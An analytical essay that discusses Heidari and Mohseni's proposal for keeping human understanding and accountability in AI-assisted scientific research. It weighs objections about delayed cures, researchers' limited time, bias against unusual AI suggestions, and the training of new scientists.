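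Heidari and Mohseni allow AI to generate candidate questions and hypotheses, and even to propose whole research agendas. A named researcher must then answer for each question the team pursues, give reasons for it and have real power to reject the AI's suggestion. Researchers don't have to prove that they chose the question themselves, because nobody can observe whether a researcher really chose an idea that an AI had put at the top of a list. Heidari and Mohseni's own paper was made in much this way. Heidari wrote the thesis and first draft without AI, but the wording of the two conditions began as suggestions from Claude, which Heidari adopted with small changes.

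Heidari and Mohseni give several reasons why understanding and control should stay with people. Understanding is valuable in itself, and it lets people notice and correct failures, including those of AI systems. A society also governs itself only if it can decide together what to pursue. The need to catch failures would matter less if someone could verify that an AI was reliable and shared human aims, but they argue that the other reasons would keep their full weight.

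Insisting that people understand the science could lead to deaths if AI-directed research would find a cure years sooner. Heidari and Mohseni answer this objection by saying that the cure could be used at once. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it, and they still use lithium that way. Under Heidari and Mohseni's rules, a treatment that works in trials goes into use labelled as not yet explained, and explaining it becomes a research priority. In an emergency, researchers may skip the work of understanding if the stakes are exceptional, a democratic process approves, the decision is public, and the results get priority for later study. Even then, people still decide which questions to pursue.

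Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent on finding another. Researchers' limited time may be a bigger problem. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 good experiments a week and a researcher can properly consider 10. The researcher can either approve the other 90 without thinking, which makes the accountability a formality, or leave them undone. Heidari and Mohseni partly avoid this problem by allowing people to delegate routine choices as long as they set the standards. In practice, researchers would approve a programme of work, with a budget and conditions for stopping, and let the agents choose the experiments within it. Judging by the companies' figures, much AI research already seems to run roughly like this.

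A harder problem is that people may not recognise a better proposal. Heidari and Mohseni don't ask anyone to disregard better ideas, so on their view discoveries are lost only when people reject a good suggestion or take too long to consider it. But Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that advance ratings did little to predict how projects would turn out, and the scientists that Bao and colleagues surveyed preferred hypotheses like their own. People with real power to reject an AI's suggestions would probably reject some of the best ones, especially the unusual ones. Requiring them to explain their rejections in public, as Heidari and Mohseni propose, would expose the bias without removing it.

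They also argue that people would still need to set research priorities even if an AI could work out what people value and choose accordingly. An AI that could predict an election perfectly would not make the election unnecessary, because the winner's authority comes from people deliberating and voting. They say research priorities get their authority the same way.

The comparison with elections is strongest for decisions like how to divide funding between cancer and malaria, where the people affected have a claim to be heard. It is weaker for a laboratory's choice between two catalysts. Hardly anyone deliberates about that now, and a patient waiting for the drug would not obviously be wronged if an AI made the choice. The comparison also idealises present practice, in which scientists and funders choose most questions with little public input. Heidari and Mohseni concede this and say it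 is a reason to include more people. It also means that handing some of these choices to AI would take less away from the public than the comparison implies.

The need to train new researchers seems to strengthen the case for keeping people in charge. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well afterwards and were worse at finding errors, without saving a significant amount of time. If people also learn to judge experiments by running them and working out why they fail, a laboratory that has agents carry out all its experiments may gradually lose the people who can choose which ones to run. Heidari and Mohseni recommend that early-career researchers choose questions, carry out methods and interpret results without AI until they can do these things competently. That would slow trainees down now, and laboratories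 competing on speed have little reason to agree to it unless universities and funders reward them.
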